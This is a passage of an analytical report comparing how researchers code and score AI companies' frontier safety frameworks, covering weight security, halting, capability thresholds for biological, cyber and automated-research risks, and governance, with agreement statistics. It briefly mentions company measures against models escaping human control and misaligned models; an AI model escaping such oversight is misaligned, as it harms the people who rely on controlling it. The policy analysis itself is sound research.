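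| xAI | Unnamed "risk owners" | May notify law enforcement of an imminent threat |
| NVIDIA | "Separate teams" | None |

Eight companies name an officer or body, while the other four refer to responsible people in general terms. METR's definition leaves open whether to count a company that has a board but no outside check, such as Naver. A coder who required both halves of the definition would mark Naver and NVIDIA absent, reducing the count from twelve to ten, and accountability would no longer be a universal element. Requiring regular review by outsiders would leave only two companies, Anthropic and G42.

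The lower counts could be unfair to some companies. METR chose these passages to show that a framework contains the element, so it had no reason to quote every relevant sentence. A coder with the full documents might find an outside check in Naver's framework that METR did not quote.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues, reports that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto. METR's passages name a final decision-maker for model releases in at least a few cases. At OpenAI it is the chief executive or a delegate, and at Microsoft it is the executive officers or their delegates. At Cohere, the chief executive has given the Chief Scientist final authority over whether products are ready for customers. Cohere is among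 the clearest on who decides, although it has the lowest total in the grid.

### One passage, two yeses

METR cites the same passage from Google DeepMind as evidence that its framework covers both halting deployment and halting development. The passage describes when a model that has reached a threshold will count as posing an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". The conditions concern the strength of deployment mitigations and the security of the model's weights.

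The passage describes when Google DeepMind may continue, so a reader has to infer that the company will stop if the conditions are not met. The wording makes that inference uncertain. The conditions are introduced with "for example", so there may be other ways for a model to qualify. The security condition also has alternatives. The company can accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for instance because other models with similar capabilities have no better protection. It can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

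For deployment, METR has better evidence elsewhere, in the rule that Google DeepMind releases such a model only after a review of its safety case. None of the passages METR quotes contains an equally plain rule for development. A coder who required a company to state that it would stop or pause could therefore keep Google DeepMind's yes for deployment but change its yes for development. That would reduce the count for halting development from eight to seven, since the other seven companies all write of halting, pausing or stopping.

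### Weight security coded twice

METR marks weight security present in eleven frameworks, all except Naver's. Five of its passages show the range.

| Company | When the commitment applies | What it contains | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When a model needs the company's ASL-3 security standard | Protection against most attackers, through threat modelling, security frameworks and audit plans | Covers state-sponsored attackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques |
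| Google DeepMind | When a model reaches a capability threshold | A security level from 2 to 4 | The levels are recommendations |
| Meta | At each of three risk levels | Access for a few experts at the critical level and a core research team at the high level | At the critical level, only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
| xAI | At all times | Security sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor" | No standard named |
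| NVIDIA | When a model shows frontier capabilities before release | Access for essential staff and "rigorous security protocols" | The limit on access applies "initially" |

Anthropic's passage runs to several paragraphs and NVIDIA's is one sentence. Even Anthropic's is softer than it first appears, because the company promises only to develop plans for audits, which it expects to include independent checks and tests by expert attackers. Zhu found that Anthropic later moved its audit commitments from this policy to its compliance framework, and that its published account of the revision did not connect the two.

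Google DeepMind and xAI show why one scale would not be enough. Zhu's ranking of verbs puts "recommended" at the bottom and descriptions of current practice, like xAI's, at the top. But a reader has less to check xAI's claim against, because Google DeepMind's levels follow a published scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that sets out what each level should withstand. Level 2 aims to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, level 3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 4 most standard operations by leading state-level attackers. At the threshold where AI could fully automate research teams, Google DeepMind recommends level 4 but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

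All eleven passages satisfy METR's definition. However, METR explains in its commentary that security measures should become stronger as models become more dangerous. A stricter code based on that explanation would count weight security as present only if a company's requirements rise with its models' capabilities.

Based on the passages METR quotes, eight companies meet this rule: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Some have several levels, while Magic and Amazon add protections when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Cohere and xAI do not meet it, because Cohere applies the same core controls throughout and tightens access according to whether a model has been released, and xAI describes one standard for all its models. Naver remains absent.

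The element could be coded as present or absent for NVIDIA. NVIDIA restricts access once a model shows frontier capabilities, which is a kind of trigger, but there is only one step and the restriction may be temporary. If the element is coded as absent, the two sets of codes compare as follows.

| | Strict rule: yes | Strict rule: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: yes | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| METR: no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
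| Total | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The codes match for nine companies of twelve, or 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

pₒ = 9/12 = 108/144

pₑ = (11/12 × 8/12) + (1/12 × 4/12) = 92/144

κ = (108 − 92) / (144 − 92) = 16/52 = 0.31

If NVIDIA is present, the codes match for ten companies, or 83 per cent:

pₒ = 10/12 = 120/144

pₑ = (11/12 × 9/12) + (1/12 × 3/12) = 102/144

κ = (120 − 102) / (144 − 102) = 18/42 = 0.43

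Under a third reading, a recommendation is not a requirement, so Google DeepMind would also count as absent. With both Google DeepMind and NVIDIA absent, agreement would fall to 67 per cent and kappa to 0.23.

These low values show how far the row depends on a rule that METR never had to write down. They don't measure how careful METR was, because kappa normally compares two people who apply the same rule, and here the rules differ on purpose. Kappa is also very sensitive here, because METR marked only one company in the row as absent. A second coder who differed from METR only by marking one more company absent would match on 92 per cent of decisions and still have a kappa of only 0.63. With twelve decisions, one sentence in NVIDIA's framework accounts for the difference between 0.31 and 0.43.

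The strict codes also rest on excerpts, which METR chose to show that companies protect their weights. METR had no reason to look for sentences about how that protection increases, and Cohere or xAI may have written one elsewhere in their documents. The result shows how the rule can change a row, but a finding about the companies would require coding the full documents.

Several rows have now produced a second count. The table puts the stricter readings together, with NVIDIA absent on weight security.

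| Element | Stricter rule | METR's count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The threshold must concern what a model can do | 9 | 8 |
| Weight security | Requirements must rise with capability | 11 | 8 |
| Halting development | The company must state that it will stop or pause | 8 | 7 |
| Accountability | Some outside scrutiny or disclosure as well as internal oversight | 12 | 10 |

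Seven cells change from yes to no, which reduces the grid from 89 yeses (82 per cent) to 82 (76 per cent). Only deployment mitigations and updating remain universal. The change is modest because these rules are still lenient. Requiring a regular outside review would remove another eight yeses from accountability alone.

### The case for coarse codes

A yes-or-no grid is quick to make. METR needed 108 decisions to cover its twelve companies, whereas Stelling and colleagues made 780 for the same twelve, with quotations, reasoning and suggestions for each. As companies revise their frameworks, a researcher can repeat the smaller exercise much more often. The grid can also serve as a first pass that identifies missing commitments, which then don't need to be graded for quality.

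Coders also tend to agree more on simple decisions. Two Claude models checked a sample of Zhu's codes and matched them 76 per cent of the time when the options were announced, partly announced and silent. When Zhu merged the first two categories, so that the only question was whether a company had pointed to the change at all, the match rose to 94 per cent. Part of this gain is automatic, because merging categories can remove disagreements but cannot create any. Still, a fine scale that coders apply inconsistently only looks more precise, and a less detailed result has some value if different coders can reproduce it.

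Coarse codes are also good for orientation. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks are similar in many ways but differ in key respects, and that most focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, while a minority add other risks. Newcomers need this overview before the details can make sense. Codes that mark an element as absent are particularly helpful. A reader doesn't need a scale to learn that Naver's framework has no passage on weight security, or that only seven companies plan to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests.

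METR limits its claims to what its method supports. It gives a count for each element but no total for any company, and Stelling and colleagues classify its report as one that describes frameworks without scoring them. On the page listing its collection of published policies, METR writes that it does not endorse their substance and hopes that access to them will enable "dialogue, comparison, and critique".

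Readers can also use METR's quotations to find weak points in its grid. Every objection to its codes for xAI, NVIDIA or Google DeepMind is based on passages that METR printed.

This defence works only for people who read the quotations, and "twelve of twelve" is easy to repeat in a speech or briefing without them. METR could reduce this risk with little effort by publishing a short rule for each element and marking each yes that rests on an illustration, a recommendation or a discretionary verb. The grid would still be yes-or-no, but readers who saw only the counts would at least know which ones to check.

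## Whether shared threshold headings set the same threshold

METR marked capability thresholds as present in nine frameworks and lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the dangers companies cover most often. A shared heading shows that several companies worry about the same danger, but not how capable a model must become before each of them acts. To find that out, a researcher has to compare four details of the wording: whom the model helps, what the company compares that help with, whether the test concerns the model's abilities or the resulting harm, and how many tiers there are.

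### Biological and chemical weapons

The table compares the thresholds that cover help for people without expert skills or large resources. The wording comes from the second version of OpenAI's framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), METR's excerpts for Magic and G42, and, for Anthropic, an April 2026 text that Anterola and colleagues reproduce.

| Company | Wording | Actor helped | Baseline | Kind of test | Tiers |
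|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | A "novice" with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | What the model enables | Two: this one and a higher one |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | What harm would follow | Two: this one and a lower one |
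| Anthropic | "Significantly help" to make or obtain weapons and use them | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | What the model enables, if the damage could be catastrophic | Two: known weapons and novel ones |
| Magic | "can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" | A non-expert | None stated | What the model enables | One |
| G42 | "providing detailed advice, automating biological processes" | Someone with introductory biology | None stated | What the model enables | One |

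The actors in these thresholds differ more than they appear to. Google DeepMind describes them by resources, while the other four describe them by skill. Anterola and colleagues take "low to medium resourced" to imply a similar level of expertise, but a trained virologist with little money fits Google DeepMind's description and not OpenAI's. The skill labels are not comparable either. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background, while Microsoft, in the 2025 version that METR quotes, gives a STEM education as an example of a "medium-skilled" actor.

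Counting tiers can also mislead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have two, but OpenAI's upper tier covers models that help experts develop novel threats or do the work themselves. Google DeepMind added its second tier in April 2026 for attacks that would cause "significant but not severe harm", so the company still has no counterpart to OpenAI's upper tier.

A company may not apply a threshold exactly as written. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold for known weapons. On novel weapons, it conceded that many models already give "significant help" under a literal reading of the threshold. But it decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed that threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording.

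### One model and two baselines

Suppose five in 100 novices can complete a laboratory test with 2021 tools, and 20 in 100 can do so with today's best public tools. A company then builds a model with which 20 in 100 novices succeed.

The model quadruples the success rate relative to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, so it reaches the High level if the test is a fair stand-in for making a weapon. Amazon counts only help beyond what other public tools offer, and this model gives none, so it does not reach Amazon's threshold and the framework calls for no new safeguards. Both companies would get a "yes" for having a biological threshold, and each would have applied its own threshold correctly.

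Google DeepMind's baseline excludes all generative AI, including its rivals' models. If public AI models account for the rise from five to 20, the new model counts as a large improvement, though Google DeepMind must still judge whether the extra harm would be severe. For Anthropic, Magic and G42, whether it counts as a large improvement depends on a baseline that their thresholds do not specify.

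Each kind of baseline has a drawback. Under a moving baseline, the new model becomes one of next year's public tools. If its successor helps 30 novices succeed, that is only ten more than before, although it is 25 more than in 2021. A series of such models could make weapons much easier to build without any of them crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but may require safeguards that stop nobody, since someone refused by one model can use another.

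OpenAI and Google DeepMind can consider rivals' models only after one of their own models has crossed a threshold, when they decide whether its safeguards are enough. The outcome could be the same as at Amazon, but outsiders are more likely to learn how OpenAI reached it, because OpenAI has to disclose any relaxation of its safeguards.

### Cyberattack

| Company | Wording | Actor helped | Baseline | Kind of test | Tiers |
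|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None named | None stated | What the model can do | Two |
| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human intervention | None named | None stated | What the model can do | Two |
| Google DeepMind | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | None named | No generative AI | What harm would follow | One |

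A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. OpenAI's two examples of removing bottlenecks are automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets and automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. Anthropic is not in the table because its main policy no longer covers cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "critical" for different thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but its cyber level is closest to OpenAI's High, and it has no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI was still using both High and Critical on 5 November 2026, despite the planned rewrite of its framework, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

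Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability-based and Google DeepMind's as outcome-based. A model that could break into a reasonably well-defended company network without human help would reach OpenAI's High level as soon as a test established this. If most companies had good backups, and criminals used the model for only 200 extra successful attacks a year, each costing the victim $1 million, the extra harm would be $200 million a year. That is serious but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI uses to define severe harm. If Google DeepMind means anything similar by "severe scale", the model would not have reached Google DeepMind's threshold.

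Outsiders can check a capability test more easily because they can repeat it. An outcome test is closer to what people care about, but it depends on forecasts about criminals, victims and defences.

### Translating thresholds into expected harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues propose a way to translate between the two kinds of test. They define harmonisation as a minimum threshold for all companies, with a shared way of measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still set a stricter threshold.

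For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their common unit is expected harm. For each type of attack *j*, it is

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, added up over all types of attack.

Take ransomware against large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. They suppose that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of these succeed:

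0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 per cent comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten tries. Across all ten attack types in the model, the total is $67.9 billion a year if the company offers the AI model to the public.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber level describe roughly the same harm, which they summarise as help that enables large-scale attacks on defended targets. They think a common minimum is feasible there, but rule one out for OpenAI's Critical level because neither of the other two companies has an equivalent. The match between High and Google DeepMind's level is partly their interpretation, since Google DeepMind's threshold does not mention defended targets. They also accept that a model could reach High without reaching Google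 DeepMind's level.

### How much the dollar figures can bear

The numbers are the weak part of the method. Anterola and colleagues call them "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting estimates, and say nobody should use them for release decisions without independent validation. The only outside figure they use for the total is an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion in harm without AI.

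The ransomware estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Success in a simulated network may be a poor guide to success against real companies. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the chances of completing each stage of an attack, they get a success rate of 8.4 per cent, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They do not resolve the conflict between the two rates. Their calculation also assumes that AI does not help attackers who were already active. If it also raised those attackers' success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, the figure would be $32 billion.

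A larger problem is that the total differs little between dangerous models and safer ones. About 73 per cent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common, low-skill crime. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, the total is still $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion benchmark that Anterola and colleagues take from California's definition of a catastrophe. That definition refers to a single incident, not a year's losses.

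They avoid some of these problems by basing their proposed cyber threshold on the simulated attack alone. Companies would have to strengthen safeguards once a model completed the whole attack at a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had done so. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten tries, and OpenAI treated that model as High. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold. This common threshold would have required both companies to strengthen safeguards.

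One lucky success can still trigger the proposed rule, although Anterola and colleagues designed it to prevent that. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the method they specify, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. One success in ten gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent. Requiring a lower end above 5 per cent would solve this. Mythos Preview's six successes would pass, with a lower end of about 26 per cent, and GPT-5.5's two would not, at about 2.5 per cent. Anterola and colleagues preferred zero because any other number would need to be justified.

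### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues find that the companies use similar language on known biological weapons, but do not derive a threshold from it. For cybercrime, records of attacks, breaches and losses can correct a bad estimate. For sophisticated biological attacks, the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

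Existing tests of models do not show whether the companies' thresholds match. A suitable test would cover every stage of an attack, be hard enough that the best models do not already score near the maximum, and be validated by several companies. No test meets all three requirements. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest, but no other company runs them in a standard form. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise.

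The numbers are harder to interpret because an attack has several stages. An attacker has to succeed at every one, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 per cent chance of completing all the practical work. Its overall chance is 0.5 per cent. A model that makes the planning perfect doubles this to 1 per cent. That meets a threshold defined as doubling the chance of success, but not one defined as making success likely.

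Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a threshold would need without setting one. They think the real obstacles lie in the practical stages, such as obtaining materials, so the threshold would apply when experts' estimates showed a large enough improvement at those stages. They also warn that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are reducing these obstacles.

### Automated AI research

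In this area the model helps the company's own researchers, and the baseline is the speed of earlier progress.

| Company | Wording | Baseline | Kind of test | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Effect on staff | Two |
| OpenAI, Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time | Progress in 2024 | Ability, or speed of progress | Two |
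| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | "Historical rates" | Speed of progress | Two |
| Google DeepMind, automation | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google | Comparable cost | Ability | Two |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | The rate expected without significant help from AI | Speed of progress, if automation is a plausible cause | One |

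The Anthropic row gives the threshold wording that Anterola and colleagues compared, which Anthropic has since changed. They treat automated research separately because it doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm. They propose setting the threshold at a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

Anterola and colleagues compare Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds by how much progress each adds to the normal rate of *r* a year. Anthropic's doubling, kept up for a year, adds (2 − 1) × *r* = *r*. OpenAI's fivefold speed, kept up for *m* months, adds (5 − 1) × *r* × *m*/12. The two are equal when *m* is 3, which is how Anterola and colleagues interpret OpenAI's "several months". They adopt OpenAI's version because reaching it takes a more capable model, so a company with a lower threshold could accept it as a minimum.

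Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview does not reach the proposed threshold. The scores are approximate because they read them from a chart in an Anthropic report, and Anthropic calculated them from its own selection of tests.

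The example also shows that the thresholds can imply the same amount of extra progress without being equivalent. A year of progress at 2.7 times the trend would exceed Anthropic's doubling, provided that automation was a plausible cause, but would never reach the fivefold threshold. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with the proposal only because it doesn't put a number on "substantially". An earlier version of its framework gave a doubling as an example, which suggests a much lower threshold than five.

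Still, this is the most practical of the three proposals, because outsiders can calculate the rate from published scores. They would have more trouble establishing the cause of an acceleration. A company might speed up because it bought more computing power, but Anterola and colleagues argue that the acceleration would deserve attention whatever its cause.

### Whether thresholds should differ

Companies can reply that their thresholds should differ because they release different products in different ways. A model that anyone can download is open to more misuse than one that only vetted customers can reach through a monitored service. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harm from public access by a factor for each release method. For attacks like the ransomware example, the factor is 2 for downloadable weights, which raises the $12 billion to $24 billion, and 0.009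 for vetted customers, which lowers it to $108 million. These factors are guesses unsupported by measurements, but nobody disputes that the risk depends on access.

OpenAI adjusts its tests to the access users will have, for instance by retraining the model if it plans to release the weights. It may also need a new assessment when it changes how it releases an existing model. Google DeepMind notes that small, private deployments may carry substantially less risk than large or public ones.

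The reply justifies different safeguards better than it justifies different thresholds. Under a capability test, what a model can do does not depend on who its customers are, so two companies can use the same threshold and respond differently once a model reaches it. OpenAI, for example, rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and, according to CNA, released it only to a small group of vetted customers. Under an outcome test, however, the method of release changes the expected harm, so two companies could use identical wording and rightly act at different levels of capability.

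The method of release also doesn't explain most of the differences in the tables. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both mainly sell access to models on their own servers, yet they use different baselines for biological weapons and different kinds of test for cyberattacks. A company's product explains a little more, such as why Magic, which builds coding models, is tentative about biological weapons. But it cannot explain why one company measures a novice's progress against a 2021 baseline and another against what is on the market today.

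## Scoring frameworks by degree

A graded code can distinguish Amazon's nearly three pages on security from xAI's brief assurance that it has appropriate standards, while METR's grid has a yes for both. But someone must decide how many marks each passage deserves and how much each mark counts. Researchers proposed a scale for grading frameworks before most of them existed.

### A rubric from 2024

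In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out seven criteria for judging a framework. At the time, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had published one.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would risks stay acceptable? |
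| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to meet them? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
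| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

Graders give a framework a letter grade from A to F on each criterion, using 21 more specific indicators as a guide. The grade depends on how far the framework meets the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A grade of C, for example, means that the framework covers the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses.

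Several of these questions can't be answered from a framework's text alone, such as whether the company will comply with it. Credibility also doesn't depend on industry practice. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal framework might rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe, in which case a company that followed every current recommendation would still fall short.

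"A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" suggests three ways to apply its rubric. Outside researchers can fill in a survey or take part in a Delphi study, in which they compare their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades. An auditor with access to confidential information and key staff can also grade the framework, and is probably the only one who could judge compliance with much confidence.

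The only grades in the paper are samples for five unnamed frameworks. Its stated limitations include that graders may struggle to tell the six letter grades apart, that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that all seven criteria count equally although they probably don't matter equally.

### Sixty-five criteria with weights

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which SaferAI published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, uses a checklist for each of 65 criteria instead of broad questions. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks, apparently in the same versions that METR read for its December grid. They took the criteria from a risk management framework that three of them had helped write and that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

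The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and explanations of how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept, and the thresholds for capabilities and safeguards that follow from it.
- Risk treatment covers model weight security, deployment mitigations, measures against models that escape human control, and checks that all of these keep working.
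- Risk governance covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, audits, the board, staff culture and disclosure.

Scorers could give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the topic, 25 that it gives limited information, 50 that it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 that it couldn't reasonably be improved. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. A company that "may consider" a measure scores lower than one that promises it.

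### From a quotation to a score

One criterion on the checklist is whether a company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Describing a scenario is enough to meet it.

Meta scored 75 per cent. Its framework lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50 per cent because it gives a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent. It ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it declines to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models.

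The criterion is worth a third of a group that carries 80 per cent of a topic, which carries 35 per cent of a dimension, which carries 25 per cent of the total:

1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.023

Meta's 75 per cent adds 1.75 points to its total, and Google DeepMind's 10 per cent adds 0.23. Meta's total is 21 per cent and Google DeepMind's is 20. If the scorers had given Google DeepMind 50 per cent here, as they gave xAI, its total would have risen by 0.9 points and passed Meta's.

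Meta's high mark is also open to question, because a list of outcomes to prevent does not establish how likely an outcome must be before the company will act. Another criterion covers likelihood, and no company scored above 10 per cent on it. SaferAI's example of a full answer is a limit of less than a 1 per cent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage a year.

### The scores beside METR's counts

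The table puts the scores next to the number of yeses in METR's grid.

| Company | METR's yeses | Overall score | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
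| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median | 8.5 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The six companies with nine yeses in METR's grid score from 18 to 34 per cent. The other six score from 8 to 18 per cent, a narrower range, although their counts in the grid differ by up to four yeses. On governance, the nine-yes companies range from 12 per cent for Google DeepMind to 49 per cent for Anthropic. Despite their equal counts, these six companies have not promised roughly the same things.

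However, the order of the companies hardly changes. METR's six are also the six highest scorers, with Amazon and Microsoft tied. METR's totals put one company ahead of the other in 50 of the 66 pairs, and the scores reverse only two of these. Magic has more yeses than xAI and NVIDIA but scores lower than both. The rank correlation is 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. METR's totals would have been enough for a rough ranking, and they required about a seventh as many decisions.

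### Where the two methods disagree

Six of METR's elements have a close counterpart among the 65 criteria. The table gives the range of scores for companies METR marked yes and for those it marked no.

| METR's element | Nearest criterion | Scores with a yes | Scores with a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Thresholds defined in words | 25% to 50% | 10% |
| Weight security | Security measures precisely defined | 0% to 90% | 0% |
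| Deployment mitigations | Mitigations precisely defined | 10% to 50% | No company |
| Halting development | Policy to put development on hold | 10% to 50% | 0% to 50% |
| Elicitation | Testing effort that matches a real attacker's | 25% to 90% | 0% |
| Evaluation timing | Frequency of evaluations | 0% to 100% | 0% |

METR's "no" codings agree well with the percentage scores. The five companies it marked "no" on elicitation are the only five that scored 0 per cent, and the three it marked "no" on capability thresholds are the only three that scored 10 per cent.

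METR's yeses are less reliable. On evaluation timing, METR gives OpenAI, Meta and Amazon a yes, while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI give them 0 per cent. SaferAI was looking for a regular schedule, such as Anthropic's, which combined a fixed interval with an increase in computing power. METR's definition also covers testing before release, which a company can promise without fixing any interval. Neither is wrong, because they used different criteria under similar headings.

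Halting is the only element where the two methods contradict each other in both directions. METR marked Google DeepMind yes on halting development and xAI no, but Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent and xAI scored 50 per cent, the joint highest. The scoring criterion also covers withdrawing a released model, which accounts for part of xAI's score.

The finer criteria can also separate a company's security goal from the means of reaching it, whereas a single yes on weight security would not show which of the two is lacking. Meta scored 75 per cent for stating how secure its weights must be at each level of capability, but 10 per cent for describing the measures. Amazon scored 50 per cent for the goal and 90 per cent for the measures, partly because it names its encryption standards.

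### Weak areas and the best of every company

No company scored above 10 per cent on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and nine scored zero. None reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk is acceptable. The median score for measures against loss of human control was 6 per cent, because most companies describe research they intend to do.

Independent oversight is also weak. Only Anthropic clearly described an executive role responsible for risk, and seven companies had no internal audit of their AI risk management. OpenAI and Naver scored 90 per cent for board oversight, and no other company scored above 25 per cent.

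Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best-scoring provision for every criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54 per cent, three times the median, in the text as revised in March 2026. The abstract of the December 2025 version gave 52 per cent. The current figure is the rounded average (53.75) of the ceilings for the four dimensions, which are 47, 39, 54 and 75 per cent.

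The best scores are highest for governance and lowest for analysis. One explanation is that companies could readily copy risk officers and audits from banking, but have no existing method to copy for estimating the risk from a new AI model. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score comes from a company outside the five with the most capable models. Those companies may have good ideas to copy, or they may find ambitious promises easy to make because their own models rarely test them.

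### What grading picks up when a framework changes

When xAI replaced its draft framework with a final one in August 2025, its total in METR's grid rose from five to six, partly because of a new yes on accountability. But SaferAI lowered several of xAI's scores. The draft committed xAI to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately of certain threats. In the final version, xAI writes that it "may" give outside testers unredacted copies of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. METR cites the weaker sentence about law enforcement as part of its evidence for the yes on accountability.

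Stelling and colleagues found a more serious change in a footnote to the same revision. The draft set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month later, no longer contained the specific thresholds. METR marked xAI "yes" for capability thresholds in both of its editions.

Scores go out of date in the same way as presence codes. SaferAI gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 75 per cent on elicitation, but the current version no longer specifically promises elicitation. Losing those marks alone would lower Anthropic's overall score by about 1.1 points, slightly more than its lead over OpenAI. A full rescore might add points elsewhere, but until then Anthropic's first place applies only to a version that is no longer in force.

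### How much the weights decide

Stelling and colleagues set the weights, including the equal quarter for each dimension, according to their own view of what matters for risk management. Anthropic leads OpenAI only because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19 per cent of the total and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first. If governance didn't count at all, G42 would fall from third to fifth.

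Averaging can also give companies with different strengths the same total. xAI and NVIDIA both have 16 per cent, but xAI scored 22 per cent on identifying risks and 5 on treating them, while NVIDIA scored 14 on both and did better on governance. An official would need the separate scores to see that xAI did more to describe the dangers and NVIDIA did more to describe protections.

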